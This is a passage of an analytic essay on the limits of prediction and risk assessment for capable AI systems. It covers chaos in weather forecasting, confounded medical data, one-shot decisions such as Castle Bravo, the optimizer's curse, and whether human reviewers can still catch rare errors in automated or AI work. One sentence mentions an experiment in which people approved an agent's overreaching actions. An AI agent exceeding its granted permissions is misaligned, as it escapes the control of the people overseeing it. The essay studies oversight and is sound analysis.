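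The formula assumes that small errors grow at the same rate as large ones. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in the atmosphere they grow faster. Errors in forecasting a storm system double about every three days, but errors in a single cloud double sooner, and errors in the eddies inside it sooner still. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates the consequence with a weather model that is accurate for 7 days. Halving the spacing of its grid brings in smaller features whose errors grow twice as fast, so it adds only 3.5 days. Halving it again adds 1.75 days, and the total never exceeds two weeks:

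**7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days**

Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion impose such a limit. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) cites simulations and past forecasts as evidence that the atmosphere sometimes has one. *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates that forecasts for the middle latitudes are useful for about 10 days, and that cutting the initial error to a tenth would add at most about 5 more days, even with a nearly perfect model.

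### A test of the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to challenge the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they made a forecast from a standard reconstruction of the weather at that moment. They compared the forecast with what had happened, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in such reconstructions.

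After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average, and the least improved forecast had 77% less. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, which the researchers adjusted to match 32 days of weather, some skill lasted for 33 days. The model's grid squares are about 110 kilometres wide at the equator, so these results apply to large weather patterns, not individual thunderstorms.

Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find these starting conditions, and they acknowledge that they cannot find them in real time. The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When they used the same starting conditions in another model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% in GraphCast on the same day. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which may explain some of the difference.

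GraphCast also doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors behind Lorenz's limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this failing in AI weather models to training data that leave out small, fast processes. It compares versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward in steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grew much faster, somewhat as they do in physics-based models, and skill lasted only 2.0 days. Leaving out the small processes seems to help these models forecast large patterns, but it makes them unreliable for estimating how much those processes limit prediction.

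Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the same model. They think small errors may affect large patterns less than Lorenz supposed. That is possible, but finding a good starting point in hindsight is much easier than measuring one beforehand. If they are right, the limit on forecasting large patterns would be at least twice as long as most meteorologists believed, and better measurement would improve forecasts more than Lorenz's argument implies.

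### What stays predictable

Averages can be predictable even when chaos makes the details unpredictable. ECMWF, the European weather centre, can predict monthly average sea temperatures linked to El Niño months ahead, but not whether it will rain on a particular afternoon. An agent that buys fuel for a power grid mostly needs a forecast of how cold the winter will be, so the limit on daily forecasts may matter little.

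Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that even averages can be unpredictable if a system switches between patterns of behaviour. They suspect that some human behaviour is unpredictable for any intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that where the brain is chaotic, even a nearly perfect copy would diverge from the original within about a second. But people are often quite predictable, as the page acknowledges, and chaos in brain recordings is hard to tell from ordinary noise. The case for a strict limit on prediction is much stronger for weather than for people.

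### When two explanations fit the same data

More data of the same kind may not help if several explanations predict the same records. Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with a serious infection. Doctors gave a drug to 1,000 of them, and 300 of those 1,000 died. Of the 1,000 who didn't get it, 100 died. An AI system has to recommend whether the hospital should keep using the drug.

One explanation is that the two groups were equally ill and the drug is poisonous. Another is that doctors gave the drug only to the sickest patients, half of whom would have died without it. The records don't include how ill each patient was, so both explanations fit them exactly:

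| | The drug is harmful | The drug helps, but sicker patients got it |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 1,000 treated patients | 300 | 300 |
| Deaths among 1,000 untreated patients | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths among the treated patients if they hadn't got the drug | 100 | 500 |
| Effect of withdrawing the drug | 200 fewer deaths | 200 more deaths |

The severity of the illness is a confounder, meaning that it affects both which patients get the treatment and how they do. A million more records like these would show the same 30% and 10%. A system with extensive medical knowledge might rate the second explanation as more likely, since doctors often save strong drugs for severe cases, but it couldn't confirm this from these records.

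An experiment could show whether the drug helps or harms patients. The hospital could take patients who would normally get the drug and give it to a random half of them. If the untreated half died less often, the drug would be harmful, and if they died more often, it would be helping. Sometimes an accident, such as a shortage that leaves similar patients untreated, allows the same comparison. Recording how sick each patient was would also help, but only if doctors weren't choosing patients by something else that the hospital didn't record.

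Weather researchers have a version of this problem because a bad forecast could come from a wrong starting state or a faulty model. In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself. This reduced the error about as much as correcting the starting conditions did, as did many mixtures of the two corrections. They therefore couldn't tell from the quality of the forecast which correction was right.

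The researchers then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the improvements in the two models from 64% to 10%, which suggests that more of the remaining changes corrected errors in the weather data. But both models learned from the same reconstruction of past weather, so an error in it could cause errors in both.

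### How close forecasts are to the limit

It's hard to tell an irreducible error from one that a better forecaster would avoid. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had thousands of pieces of information about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other outcomes. They barely beat a simple model with four variables.

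Many teams tried different methods and did about equally badly, so a cleverer method probably wouldn't have helped much with the same data. The children's lives may still have been predictable from more or better data. The study covered only about 4,000 families, so a larger one might reveal more patterns, and the surveys probably missed things that mattered, such as a supportive teacher.

Forecasts of world events have more room for improvement. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its ongoing comparison of people and language models. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, had a Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute expected models to catch up around late 2026 if the trend continued. Earlier models were clearly not at the limit, because later ones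 beat them on the same kind of question.

Researchers can't tell from the scores where the limit is. A forecaster who knows the exact probability p of an event still has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), because the outcome is uncertain. The best expected average is 0.21 if every event has a 70% chance, and about 0.05 if every event has a 95% chance. Researchers can't calculate this minimum for real questions because they don't know the true probabilities. They could, however, check whether combining human and AI forecasts gives better scores than either alone. If it did, neither would be using all the available information.

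Weather forecasts could also be improved. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, AI models now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, but still struggle with extremes without precedent in their training data. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for a simulated year and found that some became unstable, drifted or stopped following the seasonal cycle. Chaos doesn't explain these failures, because other models in the same test remained stable.

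Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects such limits to matter even for very powerful AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he lists a lack of data and the complexity of chaotic systems among the things that intelligence alone can't overcome, along with slow experiments, human institutions and physical laws. He also expects intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by designing better experiments. This seems right for the hospital's drug, since someone can go and find the missing fact, but intelligence would help much less in predicting the thirteenth bounce of a pinball.

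AI Impacts draws a similar distinction with games. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, computers play chess far better than people, and nobody can predict a long run of pinball. AI Impacts also discusses Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that intelligence gives less advantage over long periods because detailed prediction stops working. It accepts that the advantage may be smaller than people expect, but doubts that it falls to nearly nothing. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that, despite these limits, a system far more intelligent than people could still outsmart them.

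### Acting well without knowing

A system that can't predict an outcome may still be able to choose an action that works whatever happens. Heninger notes that professional pinball players don't try to predict long runs of bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that returns it to them, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* says more generally that a well-designed AI would look for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

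An AI system can also hedge. Palmer describes relief agencies that used to wait for a disaster before sending supplies. Now they choose a probability in advance and send supplies if the forecast exceeds it. If sending early costs $1 million and avoids $5 million of harm when a storm hits, the agency should send supplies whenever the chance of a storm is above 20%. At 30%, sending them is a good decision even though they will be unnecessary 7 times out of 10, because over ten such warnings the agency will spend $10 million to avoid about $15 million of harm.

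A plan can also leave room for correction. AI Impacts gives the example of cloud seeding, which can partly control the weather if people adjust it every day as new measurements come in. They need only the next day's forecast, even though the forecast for next month may be useless.

When the missing information can be obtained, getting it may be the best action. Suppose the hospital's system gives each explanation of the drug records a 50% chance, and the hospital expects 10,000 more patients like those treated before. If the system recommends a policy for all of them now, it has an even chance of causing 2,000 unnecessary deaths, or 1,000 on average. If the hospital first runs a trial on 1,000 of them, half will get the worse option and about 100 will die unnecessarily, but the hospital can then treat the other 9,000 correctly.

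A system that can't predict an outcome can still avoid a harmful mistake by hedging or waiting. This is a strong argument against the claim that chaos means capable systems must keep causing accidents. But hedging costs money, and waiting isn't possible when a patient needs treatment tonight. The argument also holds only if the system can estimate its own uncertainty fairly accurately.

### Uncertainty the system doesn't know about

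Suppose the hospital system doesn't account for the possibility that doctors might have chosen sicker patients for the drug. It finds a 20-point difference in death rates, with a standard error of about 1.7 points, and concludes that the drug is almost certainly harmful. With 100 times as many records, the standard error would fall to about 0.17 points. The extra data would make the system more confident without making it more likely to be right. It would see no reason to run a trial, and if the drug actually helps, withdrawing it would kill people.

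Relief agencies could have the same problem with forecasts. To estimate the chance of a storm, forecasters typically run about 50 simulations from slightly different starting conditions and count how many produce one. If the model can't represent a storm worse than any in its training data, all 50 may miss it. The agency would see a probability near zero and hold back its supplies, even though its rule for acting on forecasts was sensible.

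*Diffusion Deviation and Divergence* (2018), an abstract for a talk on forecasting, argues that faults in a model's structure prevent fully dependable probability forecasts, much as chaos prevented exact ones. That may be too pessimistic for familiar situations. Forecasters can compare past probabilities with what happened, and if storms arrive twice as often as predicted, they can correct the model. They can't do this for a kind of event that has never happened or is too rare for the available record.

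Intelligence can reduce errors caused by missing data, though it can't reduce chance. A more capable system is more likely to think of the missing variable, or to notice that its data include no similar storm. But it still has to suspect a gap before it can hedge against it, and the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested had become more accurate without consistently getting better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

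## Decisions that cannot be tried first

Suppose an AI system has planned 3,000 pesticide trials without a harmful mistake. A government then asks it whether to release mosquitoes with a genetic change that will spread through the whole wild population. This is a one-shot decision, because nobody can rehearse it under real conditions or undo it afterwards, though people can disagree about what counts as undoing, as Dai and Shah did. By the rule of three, the system makes a harmful mistake in at most about 1 in 1,000 pesticide trials, but those trials are much weaker evidence about whether it will make one in advising on the mosquitoes.

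The record helps a little. The advice on mosquitoes might take 30 steps of reasoning, and the system may have done most of these kinds of step thousands of times before, such as estimating how far an insect flies. Its record can show that it rarely gets them wrong, but not that it has included every step it needs. With pesticides, the system would discover a missing step when a trial went badly and could include it next time, but with the mosquitoes it would find out too late.

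### Two nuclear calculations

During the Second World War, some of the physicists building the first atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If this released enough energy to fuse more nuclei, the whole atmosphere could burn. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk.

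Physicists could not safely test whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, so they had to calculate it. Hans Bethe said in a 1991 interview, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, that Emil Konopinski showed at Los Alamos that it could not. Konopinski, Edward Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. Where they didn't know a quantity, they chose the most dangerous plausible value. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, so the reaction would die out. But the margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, and they recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data.

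The atmosphere didn't ignite, but the outcome could have been the same if the calculation had been flawed. A later calculation did go wrong, for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that the United States carried out at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

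According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, about 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which the designers' model of the explosion ignored. Neutrons turned the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a powerful fusion fuel, according to The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It*. The designers understood the general physics but had left out a reaction that mattered enormously.

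In the official history, *Castle Bravo*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) report that the designers had also calculated an upper limit as high as 15 megatons, which they thought unlikely but possible. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, kept aircraft at a distance in case the yield was even higher. This may have saved lives, since a generous safety margin can protect people from an omission that nobody has noticed.

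The precautions against fallout were much worse. Fallout overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation, and a Japanese fisherman died. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached inhabited atolls even at the expected yield, because the mushroom cloud would still have been huge. The planners had evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll before Mike, an earlier 10.4-megaton test, but measured surprisingly little fallout. Partly for that reason, they didn't evacuate anyone before Bravo. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* includes the islanders' petition to end the tests and decisions to delay their return to Rongelap Atoll because it was unsafe.

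### The chance that the calculation is wrong

An expert who calculates that a disaster has a 1 in a billion chance of happening is assuming that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Ord and colleagues point out that the true risk includes the chance that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. The risk is then

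**(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001**

This is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Refining the calculation to give 1 in a trillion would make practically no difference.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Papers can also have serious flaws without being retracted.

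The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. One example is the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York that some people feared could turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. A key analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error.

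The argument did contain a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural particle collisions hadn't destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space. But people can only observe that their own planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The accelerator had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion per year, so the flaw hadn't hidden a serious danger. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 in a million rather than 1%, the total risk in the earlier example is only about 2 in a billion.

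A flaw in the calculation could mean that the true risk is lower or higher than calculated, but an estimate of 1 in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that people have to use rough probabilities when they can't avoid a choice, because doing nothing is also an option they need to assess.

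A more capable AI system would presumably make fewer flawed arguments. But at most 1 in 10 million of its arguments could be flawed if possible flaws are to add no more than 1 in a billion to the risk in the example. By the rule of three, showing this would require checking 30 million comparable arguments and finding no serious flaw in any of them.

Finding a second argument is more practical. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about 1 in 90 million. Physicists took a similar approach to black holes in a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator near Geneva. They argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate. Any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and natural collisions would already have revealed the danger. If black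 holes were stable and uncharged, the survival of very dense stars would rule out the ones that could destroy the Earth quickly.

Even so, extremely small probability estimates should be treated with suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰, and warns that an error in such a figure is far more likely than the disaster itself. Asking a second copy of the same AI model to check the estimate wouldn't help much, because it would probably overlook the same things.

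### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A system that compares many plans and picks the one with the highest estimate will also usually pick one it has overrated, even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose three plans are each worth $10 million, and the system's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $2 million. The highest estimate will average $11.7 million, which is 0.85 standard deviations too high.

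*The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name of this effect to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The effect grows with the number of options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces their figures of 1.03 standard deviations for four equally good options and 1.54 for ten. For n such options, the average overestimate in standard deviations is

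**∫ x × n × F(x)^(n − 1) × f(x) dx**

Here F(x) is the chance that a single error is below x, f(x) is the density of the errors at x, and the integral runs over all possible errors. For 1,000 options the integral is about 3.2, so the system would estimate the value of a plan worth $10 million at about $16.5 million. Similarly, a system that searches 1,000 plans for the safest will tend to choose one whose danger it has underestimated.

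Equally good options are the worst case, because the system gains nothing by choosing between them. If one option is clearly better, the system will usually pick it for good reason. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, give these results for three options with equal gaps between their true values:

| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard deviations | Average overestimate as first published | Corrected average overestimate | Chance of choosing the best option |
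|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

An error in the simulation made the first set of figures too low, so even a careful paper about misleading estimates contained the kind of mistake that Ord and colleagues warn about.

Shared errors make the curse weaker. If every plan depends on the same forecast of demand, an error in it will raise or lower all the estimates together without favouring one plan. A company that chose plans this way every month would also soon notice that they kept falling short, and would learn to discount its estimates. For a decision it makes only once, it has to work out the discount beforehand.

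#### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with a prior, meaning what the decision maker believed about such plans before estimating their values. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the corrected value is

**m + w × (estimate − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)**

In this formula, m is the average value of such plans, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose m is $10 million and τ and σ are both $2 million, so the weight w is one half. Among 1,000 such plans, the highest estimate will average about $19.2 million. The correction reduces this to about $14.6 million, the chosen plan's average true value.

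If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction won't change which plan looks best, but it can change whether that plan is worth doing. If there is a safe alternative worth $15 million, a system that corrects its estimates will usually choose the alternative, while one that doesn't will usually gamble on the plan.

This works only if the prior is sound. If the system wrongly believed that τ was $6 million, w would be 0.9 and the corrected value would be about $18 million, so the system would gamble after all. Ben-Haim asks where these probability distributions are supposed to come from. An oil company can use records of earlier wells, but nobody has records of similar mosquito releases, and a prior based on pesticide trials could be badly wrong.

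He suggests looking instead for the plan that would remain acceptable despite the largest errors. Suppose a plan has to earn at least $12 million. Plan A is estimated to earn $20 million, with a typical error of $5 million, so an error 1.6 times the typical size would bring it down to the minimum. Plan B is estimated to earn $16 million, with a typical error of $1 million, so it could withstand an error four times the typical size and is better by this standard. The method doesn't need a prior for the plans' values, but somebody still has to judge how large the errors are likely to be.

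### Small risks taken many times

A risk that seems acceptable once can become unacceptable when it is taken many times. If 1,000 decisions each carry an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. To keep the total risk below 1%, each decision would need a risk of no more than about 1 in 100,000. If 1,000 copies of a system each made one decision with an independent 1 in 1,000 risk, every copy could correctly report that its own plan was 99.9% safe, and a disaster would still be more likely than not.

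Risks add up less if they have a common cause. Suppose 1,000 decisions rely on one theory that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Every decision is safe if the theory is right and disastrous if it is wrong. The chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 however many of the decisions people make. In this extreme case, the first success would show that the rest were safe. Limiting a system's total risk therefore requires knowing where the risk comes from as well as how large it is.

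### Ways to avoid deciding blind

Before taking an irreversible action, a capable system could simulate the decision, run a pilot, divide the project into stages or wait until it knows more. These options address much of the worry about one-shot decisions, but each is sometimes unavailable.

Simulation works when it includes the processes that matter. Running the Bravo designers' model a million more times wouldn't have revealed the effect of lithium-7, because the model didn't include it. Laboratory measurements of how lithium-7 reacts with fast neutrons might have revealed it. A system can also assume the worst about whatever is unknown, as Konopinski and his colleagues did, but that doesn't help if every option then looks unacceptable.

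A pilot needs to be safe and to involve the same dangers as the full project. The government could release its mosquitoes on a remote island first, but one insect that reached the mainland could start the full release by accident. The island might also be too small to show what happens to birds that normally fly elsewhere to feed. As the Mike test showed, a reassuring pilot can also lead people to drop precautions they still need.

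Dividing a project into stages gives people a chance to stop. Bravo was the first in a series of tests, and its success made another design obsolete. Kunkle and Ristvet report that scientists cancelled that design's test, although the bomb was already on site and might have had the highest yield of any American device. But stopping later tests couldn't help the people Bravo had already harmed. Stages also have to be far enough apart. If a harm takes ten years to appear and a new stage begins every year, the project will be ten stages further on before anyone notices.

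Waiting is often the safest choice, but it may be impossible during an epidemic, or mean falling behind a faster rival. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device that a bomber could carry, and the Americans sped up their own programme in response. Even a short wait requires a flexible schedule. Bravo was ready by 27 February, but the task force had orders not to begin before 1 March. Kunkle and Ristvet think the winds would have been somewhat better on 27 or 28 February. The scientific director, Alvin Graves, wrote afterwards that he would rather get a test ready as early as possible and fire when the weather was suitable.

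## Whether people can still catch errors when errors are rare

When nobody can rehearse or undo a decision, one safeguard is to have a person check it first. For example, a hospital could ask a pharmacist to approve every prescription its AI system writes. But if only one in 10,000 is dangerous, the pharmacist may approve good ones for months before a bad one appears, and may no longer be reading closely by then.

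### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of this problem and deals mainly with industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator therefore keeps the hardest cases but loses the routine ones that used to provide practice.

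Bainbridge points out that an experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may control it like a beginner. The expert also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

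Operators also need to know the current situation before they can take over. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't get that time.

Watching for trouble is hard too. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

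Even an alert reviewer may not be able to judge the work. A company often installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The problem is smaller when checking a decision is easier than making it, as when a pharmacist can look up a drug's maximum dose.

She also noted a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which later generations wouldn't have. Programmers who have always had an AI agent write their code could likewise lack the skills to check it.

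Her paper draws on earlier studies and doesn't report a new experiment. She also says that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. A programmer with an afternoon to review a change is in a much better position than a pilot with a minute to act. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her argument to office workers who monitor AI agents, but many of them could stop an agent and think, which a pilot can't do.

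Reviewers may also accept a system's suggestion with too little checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In the experiment on permission prompts described earlier, people approved many of an agent's overreaching actions. Automation bias could explain some of those approvals, though people may also have misunderstood what the agent was asking to do.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic. France's civil aviation safety investigators, the BEA, published the official account in their *Final Report* (2012). According to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the investigators traced the accident to a brief disagreement between the plane's airspeed measurements. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed.

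The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had left the cockpit, so two copilots had to take over. They made what the investigators called "inappropriate control inputs", and the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that the pilots never mentioned it. The plane fell from its cruising height of 35,000 feet into the ocean within four and a half minutes, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew (AeroSafety World, 2012).

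The autopilot, which hadn't chosen a bad course, handed over control when it lost reliable data, so the copilots had to start flying by hand just when their instruments disagreed. This closely matches Bainbridge's description of a sudden takeover.

We can't tell from one accident how much the pilots' reliance on automation contributed, because a crew that flew by hand every day might also have misread the situation. Better probes might have prevented the emergency, whatever the crew's skills. According to AVweb, Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes had deficiencies, and work to replace them had begun two days before the crash. The European regulator had analysed earlier icing events but decided not to require the replacement.

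### Experiments on automation that fails

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a pattern from their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on degree of automation (DOA), or how much help people get from a machine. More automation improved performance while the automation worked but worsened performance when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

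The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by how much the automation did, then correlated this ranking with how well people performed. With more automation, people tended to do better at routine work (an average correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1, based on 16 experiments) but worse after the automation stopped (−0.34, based on nine). The correlation after the automation stopped was −0.90, based on only two experiments, where the automation went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose what to do. In medicine, an example would be going from a program that suggests a diagnosis to one that also picks the treatment.

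These correlations describe how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much. If automation makes 1,000 routine decisions slightly better and one emergency much worse, we can't use the correlations to judge whether it was worthwhile overall. Most of the experiments used students, who may respond differently from experts.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the idea with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. With more automation, the crews handled failures no worse and their awareness of the situation improved. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in an earlier response to another researcher that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple tasks may not carry over.

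Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulated fault was in a valve in the plant, not in the automation, which guided crews through procedures and kept working. There was little reason to expect working guidance to make a broken valve harder to handle. They also noted that the study had only eight crews in each condition and didn't measure routine performance, and that the crews' own ratings did suggest they felt less involved when there was more automation.

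The objection about the valve is convincing, so the study is weak evidence against the lumberjack effect. But the objection doesn't fill the gap in the evidence about experts, and Wickens and colleagues agree that the question is still open for complex workplaces. A newer experiment, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), supports their side in a simpler setting, a simulated air traffic control task. When the automation missed a conflict between aircraft, people who had been using less automation resolved it faster.

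### Missing what rarely appears

Reviewers can do badly even if they never have to take over, because people often miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for targets such as tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

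*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that researchers have also found this effect in trained people, such as radiologists and airport security officers. One possible cause it describes is that people get used to answering "no" and do so too quickly. A manager who has clicked "approve" 500 times could develop the same habit. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* suggests another explanation, that people disengage more often when targets are rare.

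Finding a flaw in a program is different from finding a tool in a picture, because a reviewer may look straight at the faulty line and not understand what is wrong with it. Wolfe's percentages are therefore a guide to how attention can change when errors become rare, not a forecast of how many coding errors people will miss.

### How many errors get through

If p is the system's error rate per decision and m is the share of its errors that reviewers miss, then

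**uncaught errors per decision = p × m**

Applied to 10,000 decisions, Wolfe's figures give:

| | Errors in 50% of decisions | Errors in 1% of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 5,000 | 100 |
| Share that reviewers miss | 7% | 30% |
| Uncaught errors | 350 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 4,650 | 70 |
| Decisions reviewed per error caught | about 2 | about 143 |

Reviewers miss more than four times as large a share of the errors, but there are only one-fiftieth as many errors, so the number that gets through falls by a factor of almost 12. If the better system also makes 12 times as many decisions, the number of missed errors returns to about where it started, and the reviewers have 12 times as much to read.

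With 1 and 2 marking the old and new systems, uncaught errors per decision fall whenever

**m₂ / m₁ < p₁ / p₂**

The harm from inattention is limited because reviewers can't miss more than 100% of errors. If they miss 7% of the old system's errors, a new system that makes less than about one-fourteenth as many errors will leave fewer uncaught, even if the reviewers stop looking. In the table, the better system would leave 100 uncaught errors without a reviewer, compared with 350 for the worse system with one.

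Inattention could still cancel out a smaller improvement. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one item were in 1% of bags and another in 0.15%, players checking 100,000 bags would miss about 110 of the 150 rare items but only about 80 of the 1,000 common ones.

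That example uses the frequencies most likely to produce such a result. If the rare item were in 0.1% of bags, players would miss only 73. The game also compared different items that players searched for at the same time, whereas a more reliable AI system would make a given type of error less often. But AI systems make many types of error at once, and reviewers may learn to look for the common ones.

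This matters most when the rare errors are expensive. Suppose an agent processes 100,000 invoices. It gets the total wrong on 1,000 of them, at a cost of $100 each, and the bank account wrong on 100, at a cost of $50,000 each. A reviewer who catches 92% of the wrong totals and 27% of the wrong accounts catches 86% of all errors. But the errors the reviewer misses cost about $3.7 million, compared with $5.1 million without a reviewer.

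### Planting test errors

Some obvious ways to help people catch rare errors have worked poorly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which making people wait before answering, or showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, failed to solve the problem. Having two people search gave mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven methods tried by Wolfe's group helped people find more of the rare targets. That method gave people occasional bursts of images in which targets were common and told them whether they had answered correctly, but they also raised more false alarms.

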